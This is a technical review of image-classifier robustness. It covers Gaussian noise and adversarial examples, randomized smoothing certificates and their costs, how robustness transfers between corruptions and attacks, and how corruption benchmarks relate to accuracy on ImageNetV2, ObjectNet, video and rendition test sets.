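When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, the ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest "poodle" error would be 0.246 from the photograph. PGD found one at 0.189, which is fairly close to that prediction. But an attack that could aim for any class found an error at 0.024, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. If that boundary were also flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would be errors. So either the network often mistook the noisy panda for an indri, or the boundary curves sharply near the photograph.

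Ford and colleagues also compared the networks with the isoperimetric limit, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. For all five networks, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error was close to the largest possible for the network's error rate in noise. Making that distance much larger would therefore require a lower error rate in noise.

### Defences tested in noise

If the two kinds of error are linked, adversarial training should also improve accuracy in noise. The table shows accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five severities. (Speckle noise is stronger in brighter pixels.)

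| Training | Speckle noise | Shot noise | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8% | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| Adversarial | 81.8% | 82.8% | 68.8% |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 91.1% | 91.8% | 81.5% |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.4 | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.5% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on noisy images by 15 to 24 points, although its training images contained no random noise. Training on Gaussian noise gave moderate protection against PGD attacks, though less than adversarial training did. Both methods reduced accuracy on images with fog or low contrast.

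The gains from noise training can shrink sharply when the noisy images are compressed. On ImageNet, training on Gaussian noise raised a network's accuracy under that noise from 40.3% to 67.5% when the noise was added directly, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the JPEG files that ImageNet-C distributes. At the highest severity, the noise-trained network scored 57% on uncompressed images and 10% on compressed ones, although a person can barely tell them apart. The geometric argument concerns pure Gaussian noise, so the compressed files are a poor test of it.

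Ford and colleagues also tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken. These defences, which included JPEG compression, denoising, reducing the number of brightness levels, and randomly resizing the image, had only disrupted attackers' gradients. None improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues therefore recommend testing new defences on noise, which is much easier than designing a good attack.

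However, a poor score in noise doesn't prove that a defence has failed. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists small ℓ∞ changes, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 is only 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to threshold each pixel. Since most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, a threshold at 0.5 would cancel almost any change of up to 0.3. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 would push about 5% of pixels across the threshold, leaving about 37 stray specks in the image. The decision boundary is far from flat in this case, so the formula doesn't apply.

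### Turning accuracy in noise into a guarantee

Adversarial training offers no proof that a stronger attack will fail. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get one by putting noisy copies to a vote. Randomized smoothing starts with any base classifier f and builds a smoothed classifier g, whose answer is the class that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise is added to the image. In practice, a program estimates this as follows:

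1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Calculate a lower limit p on the candidate's true share of the vote, with at most a 0.1% chance that the limit is too high.
4. If p is above one half, return the candidate with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance R, whatever method an attacker uses. (With an upper limit q on the runner-up's share, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). The simpler formula sets q to 1 − p.)

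To see why, suppose an attacker adds a change r to the image. Many different base classifiers could have given the candidate a share p of the original vote. Cohen and colleagues proved that the one that loses the most votes after the change has a flat boundary at right angles to r. Even then, the candidate keeps a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖r‖₂/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖r‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The flat boundary was an assumption in the earlier formula, but here it is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for a base classifier of any shape.

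With μ = 1 − p, the certified radius has the same formula as the distance to a flat boundary. The base classifier may still have errors very close to the image, but too few to change the majority vote.

For example, if σ = 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 votes are for "dog", the lower limit p is about 98.9% and Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.29. The certified radius is then about 1.15, more than twice the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10.

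### The cost of a certificate

Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, because the statistical test can't rule out rare errors. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires stronger noise, which makes the base classifier less accurate. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, using the best noise level for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

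| Radius | Noise σ | Accuracy without a certificate | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

An ordinary network of the same design classifies about 76% of clean photographs correctly, so obtaining even the smallest certificates here lowers accuracy by 9 points.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, and Cohen and colleagues certified only 500. *RRISE* (2026), which trains a second network to predict the result of the vote, estimates that certifying all 50,000 validation photographs would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Answering without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 votes, although the program declined to answer for 12% of images.

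*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the repeated runs with an estimate from a single run, and reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. But its votes come from a simplified mathematical model of how the network responds to noise, so the certificates are only as reliable as that model.

Smoothing also needs a base classifier that works well on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images. A newer approach keeps an ordinary classifier and first cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise. The cleaned copies still differ somewhat from real photographs. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) therefore search for noise that the diffusion model removes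 badly and train the classifier on the resulting images.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy on ImageNet has risen considerably since 2019. Besides Hedayatnia and colleagues' method, the table below includes three other recent approaches:

- Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train one network to respond similarly to clean and noisy versions of an image, so it needs no separate denoiser.
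- Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use a second smoothed model to choose the noise level for each image. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' certified radii.
- Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use no noise. They build a network whose output can never move further than its input does, so a large enough lead for one class proves that no small change can overturn it.

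| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% |
| Sun and colleagues | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | – | 22.4% | – |

Hedayatnia and colleagues have the highest figures, but they tested only 100 ImageNet photographs, so their 64% has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way. Comparisons between papers are also rough. Three teams using different classifiers tested an earlier diffusion method without fine-tuning, and its certified accuracy at radius 1 was 41.4% for Lei and colleagues, 52.4% for Sun and colleagues and 54% for Hedayatnia and colleagues.

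The first three rows also use the best noise level for each radius, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in a row. Sun and colleagues wanted one system that works at every radius. On ImageNet, their system did worse at radii from 0.5 to 1.5 than the earlier diffusion method with σ fixed at 0.5, which scored 64.4% at radius 0.5. But with that σ, the earlier method can't certify a radius of 2.

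Lei and colleagues made the clearest progress on speed. A smaller version of their network, using 10,000 votes, takes 6 seconds per photograph and certifies 45.2% at radius 1. Hu and colleagues' certificates need only one run and have no chance of statistical error, but their 2-billion-parameter network correctly classifies only 41.0% of clean photographs when trained for radius 1.

Certified accuracy remains well below accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 62.8% of images, while the best network on RobustBench scores 87.3% under AutoAttack at the same radius. These are different networks, so the gap doesn't measure how much either method misses. For any one network, robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

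### Beyond ℓ2 distance

Cohen and colleagues proved that, if we know only how the votes split, the set of changes that Gaussian smoothing can certify is exactly an ℓ2 ball. Such a ball gives little protection against small changes to every pixel. For a 224 × 224 photograph, a certified radius of 1 covers an ℓ∞ change of only about two thirds of a brightness step. Changing every pixel by 4 steps, the usual ImageNet budget, gives an ℓ2 length of 6.1, twice the largest radius in their results.

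Rotations are even further from what these certificates cover. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, describes smoothing's guarantees as covering additive changes. A rotation can be written as an additive change, the rotated photograph minus the original, but that change is usually very large. If a slight tilt typically changes pixel values by 0.05, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 19, so a classifier with a certified radius of 3 could still fail on the tilted photograph. We also can't use the classifier's error rate in Gaussian noise to calculate how far we can tilt the photograph before the classifier makes a mistake, because the formulas measure distance in pixel values, not degrees.

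## Does robustness to one kind of shift carry over to another?

Robustness carries over mainly between shifts that alter images in similar ways. Training on one type of noise usually helps with other types, and often with blur and compression too, but it gives little protection against adversarial perturbations of the usual size. Adversarial training barely improves accuracy on rotated images, and on ImageNet it makes networks far less accurate on foggy images.

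The table shows how ResNet-50 networks perform on ImageNet after different kinds of training, as reported in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020). The corruption columns show averages over the five severities of ImageNet-C. The last column shows accuracy under an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, which is about a quarter of a brightness step and a sixteenth of the usual ImageNet budget. AugMix mixes several randomly altered copies of each training image.

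| Training | Clean | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast | JPEG | Weak attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76% | 29% | 27% | 46% | 39% | 53% | 18% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 76% | 58% | 38% | 44% | 39% | 62% | 28% |
| Speckle noise | – | 55% | 32% | 46% | 41% | 58% | – |
| Images repainted in other styles | 75% | 41% | 32% | 47% | 43% | 58% | – |
| AugMix | 78% | 41% | 35% | 47% | 51% | 60% | – |
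| Adversarial | 61% | 21% | 31% | 6% | 8% | 56% | 59% |

No method is best in every column. Noise training has the widest benefits for such a simple method, and adversarial training has the most uneven results.

### Training on noise

Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a trained network on batches in which half the images had Gaussian noise and half were clean. This doubled its accuracy on Gaussian noise with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. It also raised average accuracy on the 12 corruptions that aren't noise from 42.3% to 47.1%, which earlier studies had given little reason to expect.

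Training on a mixture of the five noise strengths in ImageNet-C gave 67% on Gaussian noise but only 45.2% on the other 12 corruptions. Matching the training noise strengths to those in the test therefore improved the score on noise but reduced transfer to the other corruptions.

The training recipe also seems to matter. Ford and colleagues trained a different network from scratch, adding noise of varying strength to every image, and this raised accuracy on the same compressed noise files by less than 4 points. Rusak and colleagues also tried training from scratch and got worse results than when they trained an existing network further.

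To see whether the gains were specific to Gaussian noise, they trained a second network to generate the most harmful noise it could, with each pixel's noise independent of its neighbours'. They then measured how large the noise had to be, in ℓ2 norm, to make the classifier err. For the ordinary classifier, the median across images was 39.0 with Gaussian noise and 15.7 with the learned noise. After Gaussian training, the medians were 74.8 and 31.8. Both roughly doubled, so the protection carried over to noise designed to be worse, although learned noise less than half as large as the Gaussian noise was still enough to cause errors.

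### Two studies of noise that disagree

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found almost no transfer between two kinds of noise. Uniform noise adds a random value between −w and w to each pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. A network trained on one kind did better on it than people usually do, but was close to guessing on the other. Even networks trained on eight other conditions, including one of the two noises, got only 11% to 14% right on the noise left out, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

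Laugros, Caplier and Ospici found nearly complete transfer in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019). They divided each network's accuracy under noise by its clean accuracy, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy.

| Training | Gaussian | Salt-and-pepper | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
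| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Speckle noise | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The most important difference is probably noise strength. Geirhos and colleagues converted their images to greyscale and cut the contrast to 30%, which left all pixel values between 0.35 and 0.65. They then added uniform noise with w as large as 0.9. Even at w = 0.35, the noise is as large relative to the image as noise with σ = 0.67 would be at full contrast, well above ImageNet-C's maximum of 0.38. Their salt-and-pepper noise replaced up to 95% of the pixels. By contrast, Laugros and colleagues stopped increasing their noise when it became visually disturbing to people, and their ordinary network still kept about 80% of its accuracy.

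Laugros and colleagues also used an easier task, with five broad classes such as "bird" and "fish" instead of 16. But this can't be the main explanation, because transfer also occurred with 1,000 classes in the first table, where training on speckle noise raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 29% to 55%.

Geirhos and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, which might make transfer worse but is unlikely to explain the whole conflict. An earlier paper from much the same group, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), reports that training existing networks further on uniform noise didn't help with salt-and-pepper noise either.

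Training on heavy noise may also teach a network tricks that work on only one kind of noise. In a low-contrast picture, every pure black or white pixel must be salt-and-pepper noise, so a network can learn to ignore those pixels and rely on the rest. This doesn't work for uniform noise, which changes nearly every pixel by varying amounts. None of these studies tested this explanation directly. Repeating one of the experiments with only the noise strength changed would be a good start.

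### Transfer depends on similar training images

Training on many corruptions helps with a new one mainly when some of them resemble it. Laugros and colleagues trained a network on nine alterations, including blur, rotation, translation and contrast changes, but no noise. It scored 0.83 on Gaussian noise, barely above the ordinary network's 0.81. Training on salt-and-pepper noise alone gave a score of 0.99 on Gaussian noise.

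Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, ran a similar test on the CIFAR-10 version of the corruption benchmark, leaving one corruption out of training at a time. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 68% to 93% when the network trained on everything except shot noise, but the training images still included speckle and impulse noise. Accuracy on reduced contrast rose from 82% to 90% when contrast was left out, perhaps because the training images still included fog, which also makes a picture paler. These results suggest that such training can help when a camera produces something like a known corruption, but they don't show that a network can handle an unfamiliar kind of damage.

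Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, trained ResNet-50 networks on single ImageNet-C corruptions or small groups of them, then tested each network on the rest. Robustness transferred in some cases, but the networks were mostly robust only to the corruptions they were trained on. Rusak and colleagues found broad gains from training on noise, but they used a different method. They started with a good network and kept half of every batch clean, whereas Taori and colleagues trained from scratch and drew a random corruption and severity for each image. Rusak and colleagues' method probably preserves more of what the network learned from ordinary photographs.

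### Fine detail and broad shading

Yin and colleagues propose an explanation for why robustness to one corruption carries over to some corruptions and not others. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves make up the broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves make up fine detail such as fur. Most of the variation in a photograph is at low frequencies, but Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it destroys fine detail first.

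A network trained on noise learns to rely less on fine detail. This also helps with blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which mostly damage detail. But the network also becomes more dependent on broad shading, which fog and low contrast change. For example, reducing the contrast from 1 to c turns a pixel value x into cx + (1 − c)m, where m is the average brightness. The change is (1 − c)(m − x), a faint negative of the picture, so it contains mostly low frequencies, as the picture does.

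To test the explanation, Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with the same ℓ2 norm. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training greatly reduced errors at high frequencies and slightly increased them at the lowest. The table shows average accuracy over five severities of several corruptions.

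| Training or change | Clean | Shot noise | Glass blur | JPEG | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 68% | 57% | 80% | 90% | 82% |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 94% | 92% | 80% | 91% | 72% | 57% |
| Adversarial | 87% | 83% | 80% | 85% | 73% | 77% |
| Filter that removes fine detail | 92% | 74% | 88% | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| AutoAugment | 97% | 78% | 76% | 81% | 95% | 95% |

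The row with the filter is the best evidence for the frequency account. This network was trained without noise or attacks and received images with their fine detail removed, yet it shows the same pattern of gains on noise and blur and losses on fog and contrast.

The account works less well at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, and trained a network on it. Accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%, when it should have risen if frequency were all that mattered. They suggest that a network can safely ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which hold most of the image's content. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also describes low-frequency robustness as harder to obtain.

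Some of the harm from noise training is avoidable. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues' noise training lowered accuracy in fog from 57% to 47%, and on reduced contrast from 44% to 36%. Rusak and colleagues' version, which kept half of each batch clean, lowered accuracy in fog by only 2 points and did not lower it on reduced contrast. Yin and colleagues tested on uncompressed images and Rusak and colleagues on compressed ones, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

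AutoAugment avoids the trade-off in another way, by training on a varied mixture of image operations that a search program selected to improve clean accuracy. Even with its brightness and contrast operations removed, it raised average accuracy over all 15 corruptions from 77% to 86%, compared with 83% for noise training. It improved on ordinary training for every corruption except pixelation. Varied training may therefore be more useful than heavy training on one corruption. However, it is hard to be sure that a mixture contains nothing similar to the test corruptions. Rusak and colleagues point out that one of AugMix's operations, which reduces the number of colour levels, looks much like JPEG compression.

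### Noise, corruptions and attacks

Laugros and colleagues conclude that robustness to common corruptions is independent of robustness to attacks. They have fairly strong evidence in one direction, that robustness to corruptions does not bring robustness to attacks. A network trained on all ten of their common corruptions scored 0.02 under FGSM and 0.01 under PGD, practically the same as the ordinary network. The attacks had budgets of about 1 to 13 brightness steps.

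In Rusak and colleagues' experiment, noise training raised accuracy under attack from 18% to 28%, but the attack's budget was only a quarter of a brightness step. A small gain is expected, given the geometric link between errors in noise and nearby adversarial errors, but it is too small to matter at the usual budgets.

In the other direction, adversarial training improves robustness to some shifts and reduces it for others. Laugros and colleagues found that PGD training left the average score over their ten alterations unchanged at 0.85 because large gains and losses cancelled out. The score rose from 0.81 to 0.95 on Gaussian noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 on blur, but fell from 0.87 to 0.75 on contrast and from 0.89 to 0.81 on translation.

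Even the gain on noise isn't reliable. Adversarial training improved accuracy in noise on CIFAR-10 and on Laugros and colleagues' five classes, but lowered it from 29% to 21% on the full ImageNet benchmark. That adversarially trained network is also much less accurate on clean images, but it lost more in relative terms too, keeping 34% of its clean accuracy in Gaussian noise while the ordinary network kept 39%. A larger adversarially trained network, with 152 layers and built-in denoising, did about as well in noise as its ordinary counterpart (35.2% against 35.7%) but far worse in fog (4.6% against 49.1%).

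### From one attack to another

A network that is robust to one kind of attack is often not robust to another. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of attack, then tested every network against all five. Three attacks limited the change to the pixels in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm (the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes). The fourth changed the numbers that JPEG compression stores. The fifth, an elastic attack, warped the image by moving each pixel a short distance in a similar direction to its neighbours.

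Training against elastic attacks transferred worst. When the training attacks were strong, it improved accuracy against other strong elastic attacks but lowered it against all four other kinds. Training against ℓ2 attacks worked slightly less well than ℓ∞ training against ℓ∞ attacks, but better against everything else. This makes ℓ2 training the safer choice if the type of attack is unknown, though ℓ∞ is the more common target.

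Measured transfer between attacks depends heavily on their budgets. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 and an elastic budget of 4 have no common unit, so robustness can seem not to transfer simply because one attack is much stronger. Kang and colleagues therefore used 32 combinations of attack and budget, from ones that barely reduced accuracy to ones that severely reduced it. They also showed that a badly chosen range of budgets made the ℓ1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they were.

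Robustness can also transfer better in one direction than in the other. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019), a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ1 attacks classified 53% of images correctly under an ℓ∞ attack, while one trained against ℓ∞ attacks classified about 19% correctly under an ℓ1 attack.

### A task where two kinds of robustness conflict

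Tramèr and Boneh also proved that in one artificial task, no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ changes and small movements. The task has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, and d weak ones:

x₀ ~ N(y, 1/α²) and xᵢ ~ N(yη, 1) for i = 1, …, d, where η = α/√d.

If α = 2 and d = 10,000, then η = 0.02. The strong feature has the same sign as y 97.7% of the time. A single weak feature does so only 50.8% of the time, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is also right 97.7% of the time. A classifier can do equally well with either the strong feature or the sum.

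Now suppose an adversary can change every value by up to 2η, or 0.04. If y is +1, subtracting 0.04 from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.02 to −0.02. The sum of the weak features then looks like a typical sum from the other class, and its sign is right only 2.3% of the time. A change of 0.04 barely affects the strong feature, whose sign is still right 97.3% of the time. A classifier therefore has to use the strong feature to resist this attack.

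The other attack is a small rotation or translation, with the features treated as pixels on a grid. Tramèr and Boneh model it as a rearrangement that moves the strong feature, x₀, to one of N positions. (Translations of up to 3 pixels each way give N = 49.) The weak features are interchangeable, so their sum hardly changes. But a classifier that relies on x₀ being in its usual position now receives a weak feature instead, and the adversary can choose a movement that puts one with the wrong sign there. To resist this attack, a classifier has to use the weak features.

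The theorem covers every possible classifier, including ones that combine the features in complicated ways. The average of its error rates under the two attacks is at least

1/2 − O(1/√N),

where the last term shrinks towards zero as N grows. Always answering "+1" gives an average error of 1/2, so for large N no classifier can do much better than that. The small remaining term makes sense because a classifier could add up all N positions where the strong feature might be, but a signal of about 1 would then compete with noise of about √N.

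### How far the theorem reaches real images

The conflict arises because the strong feature can be recognized only by its position, so once it moves, it looks like any other pixel. A dog's outline stays recognizable when it moves, because its pixels move together. Tramèr and Boneh say that distributions like theirs are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable.

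They therefore tested real networks on CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, rotations of up to 30 degrees and translations of up to 3 pixels. In the last column of the table, the adversary uses whichever attack works on each image.

| Training | ℓ∞ attack | Worst movement | Average of the two | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 71% | 9% | 40% | 9% |
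| Worst movements | 0% | 83% | 41% | 0% |
| Whichever attack is worse | – | – | 72% | 66% |

Training against one attack gives practically no protection against the other, but training against both works much better than one might expect from the theorem. If a network matched the accuracy of each single-attack network on the attack it was trained against, it would classify at most 71% of images correctly when the adversary can use either attack. The jointly trained network reached 66%. The trade-off between the two kinds of robustness on real images is therefore noticeable but modest, at least at these attack strengths.

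Part of the remaining gap may come from training methods rather than a true conflict. Moved CIFAR-10 images have black areas at the edges, so a simple program could detect them and send each image to the right specialist network. This would give the best possible average, about 77%, but the jointly trained networks didn't learn to do it. They also reached 100% accuracy on their altered training images, which suggests memorization, so more training data might help.

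Combined attacks are a more serious problem. Tramèr and Boneh let the adversary use part of each budget on the same image, for example half the rotation with half the ℓ∞ change. This lowered the jointly trained network's accuracy from 66% to 56% on CIFAR-10, and a similar network's accuracy from 84% to 63% on MNIST. Training on each shift separately therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to both at once.

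### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent results fit the same pattern. For example, the vision-language models in Saxena and colleagues' tests handled mild noise but not strong elastic stretching, even though their training was far more varied than that of the 2019 ResNets.

Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, passed robustness from one network to another. A "teacher" network first trains on a simple dataset with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions applied. A "student" then trains on clean images from a harder dataset. In each batch, the student learns its usual task and also learns to match the teacher in which pairs of images it treats as similar. With a CIFAR-10 teacher, this raised a CIFAR-100 student's average accuracy over clean and corrupted images from 52.0% to 57.4%.

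That test used speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation, none of which were in the teacher's training. But speckle noise closely resembles the shot noise the teacher was trained on, and Gaussian blur resembles the defocus blur it was trained on. Pogoncheff and Beyeler therefore provide good evidence that robustness can transfer between networks and datasets, but much weaker evidence that it can transfer between unrelated shifts.

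## Does robustness to synthetic shifts predict robustness to new photographs?

In the largest study of this question, Taori and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet models and found that unusual robustness to corruptions or adversarial attacks only weakly predicted accuracy on newly collected photographs. Web-scale models are much better than ordinary networks at recognizing drawings and paintings, but they do not have a matching advantage on corruptions or attacks.

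### Why clean accuracy confuses the comparison

A better classifier usually does better on every test set, including shifted ones. Across many models, scores on noisy images and on new photographs will therefore rise together, even if learning to handle noise doesn't improve scores on new photographs.

To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues first worked out how well ordinary networks do on each new test set. They took 78 networks with standard ImageNet training and plotted accuracy on the new images against clean accuracy. After the transformation logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), the points lie close to a straight line:

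logit β(x) = w · logit(x) + b.

Here β(x) is the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary network with clean accuracy x. Effective robustness is the accuracy of a model f beyond that expectation:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is clean accuracy and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test set. Relative robustness compares a modified network f′ with the network f it came from:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

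For example, suppose w = 1 and b = −ln 2, so the shift halves an ordinary network's odds of being right. A network with 80% clean accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which the shift reduces to 2 to 1, or 66.7% accuracy. The table adds two invented models, both made by modifying that network.

| Model | Clean | Shifted | Expected, β | Effective robustness, ρ | Relative robustness, τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
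| Original | 80% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 | – |
| A | 75% | 64% | 60% | +4.0 | −2.7 |
| B | 90% | 80% | 81.8% | −1.8 | +13.3 |

Model A is more accurate on shifted images than its clean accuracy predicts, but the original model is still more accurate on them. Model B is far more useful, but only because it is a better classifier in general. A good robustness method should make both ρ and τ positive.

### The natural test sets

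Most of the evidence comes from a handful of image collections:

- **ImageNetV2** repeats the procedure that produced ImageNet's own test set, with new photographs. People do about equally well on both sets, but networks do worse on the new one.
- **ObjectNet** shows objects at random rotations, against varied backgrounds and from varied viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- **ImageNet-Vid-Robust** and **YTBB-Robust** contain video frames. The simpler test uses one frame from each clip. The harder one counts a clip as correct only if the network also labels up to 20 similar neighbouring frames correctly.
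- **ImageNet-A** contains web photographs from 200 classes that a ResNet-50 misclassified.
- **ImageNet-R** contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes, and **ImageNet-Sketch** contains sketches. Neither is a test of ordinary photographs.

The straight line fits ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding) and ObjectNet well (0.95). It doesn't fit ImageNet-A, where networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance, and above that level each extra point of clean accuracy corresponds to at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. This happens because the dataset was built from images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines below and above ResNet-50's accuracy.

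### The 2020 results

Taori and colleagues tested their models under 213 conditions, including 38 types of corruption and four PGD attacks. The models included 86 that used a method meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data than usual. When the ordinary networks are excluded, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of −0.05 with robustness to attacks and 0.24 with robustness to corruptions, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation between models.

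The mismatch can be large. One ResNet-50 was trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment, which makes training images by distorting the internals of an image-to-image network. This training raised its average accuracy on corrupted images from 41.6% to 58.3%, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.08 points.

These correlations are low partly because the models had so little effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Nearly every model was within about 2 points of the line, so sampling error probably makes up a noticeable part of the differences between them. The safer conclusion is that almost nothing people had tried by 2020 helped much on ImageNetV2. On single video frames, the correlation with corruption robustness was higher, at 0.61 for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.52 for YTBB-Robust.

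Training on more data helped most consistently, but the gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points there, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had about 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google images had −0.23. Shrinking the standard training set to as little as 1/32 of its size lowered accuracy but didn't change effective robustness, so the number of images can't be the only factor.

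### Where robustness methods did help

Adversarially trained models did well on the harder video test, with effective robustness averaging 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ by small changes, a little like those in adversarial training. But adversarial training had also greatly reduced their accuracy. For the ResNet-50 versions, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust, so they were in the same position as model A.

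Some simple forms of training on corruptions did better on YTBB-Robust's single frames. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images had an effective robustness of 5.4 points and a relative robustness of 6.3. One trained on images with Gaussian noise had 3.6 and 4.0. These gains did not appear consistently on the other natural test sets.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made the strongest case against the pessimistic view in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), which introduced both ImageNet-R and DeepAugment. They found that training on synthetic alterations helped models classify renditions. Taori and colleagues added both to their own study and confirmed the gain. A larger network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. An adversarially trained network with built-in denoising reached 22.7 points, and its relative robustness was also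 positive, at 5.7. The largest gain, 29.1 points, came from training on extra data, which may itself have included renditions.

Across all models with non-standard training or design, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-R was only 0.35. It was 0.76 among those with a robustness method other than adversarial training, so for that group a corruption benchmark predicted performance on renditions fairly well. This is probably because a painted dog has no real fur, so a network that relies less on fine texture should do better on paintings as well as on noisy images. DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, where objects have their normal textures.

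### What an average can hide

Averaging scores over many corruptions can hide one that predicts accuracy on new photographs. Suppose a benchmark has 15 corruptions whose scores are independent and have equal variance, and only one of them correlates with accuracy on new photographs. If that correlation is r, the average score has a correlation of r/√15, so 0.56 would shrink to 0.14. Real corruption scores are not independent, but averaging dilutes the correlation in a similar way.

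Taori and colleagues also calculated the correlations for each corruption separately. The table gives some of them, using the compressed ImageNet-C files for the individual corruptions. (The first two rows differ slightly from the headline figures because the calculation was not quite the same.)

| Synthetic shift | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Video, single frames | Video, neighbouring frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
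| Average of corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Average of attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
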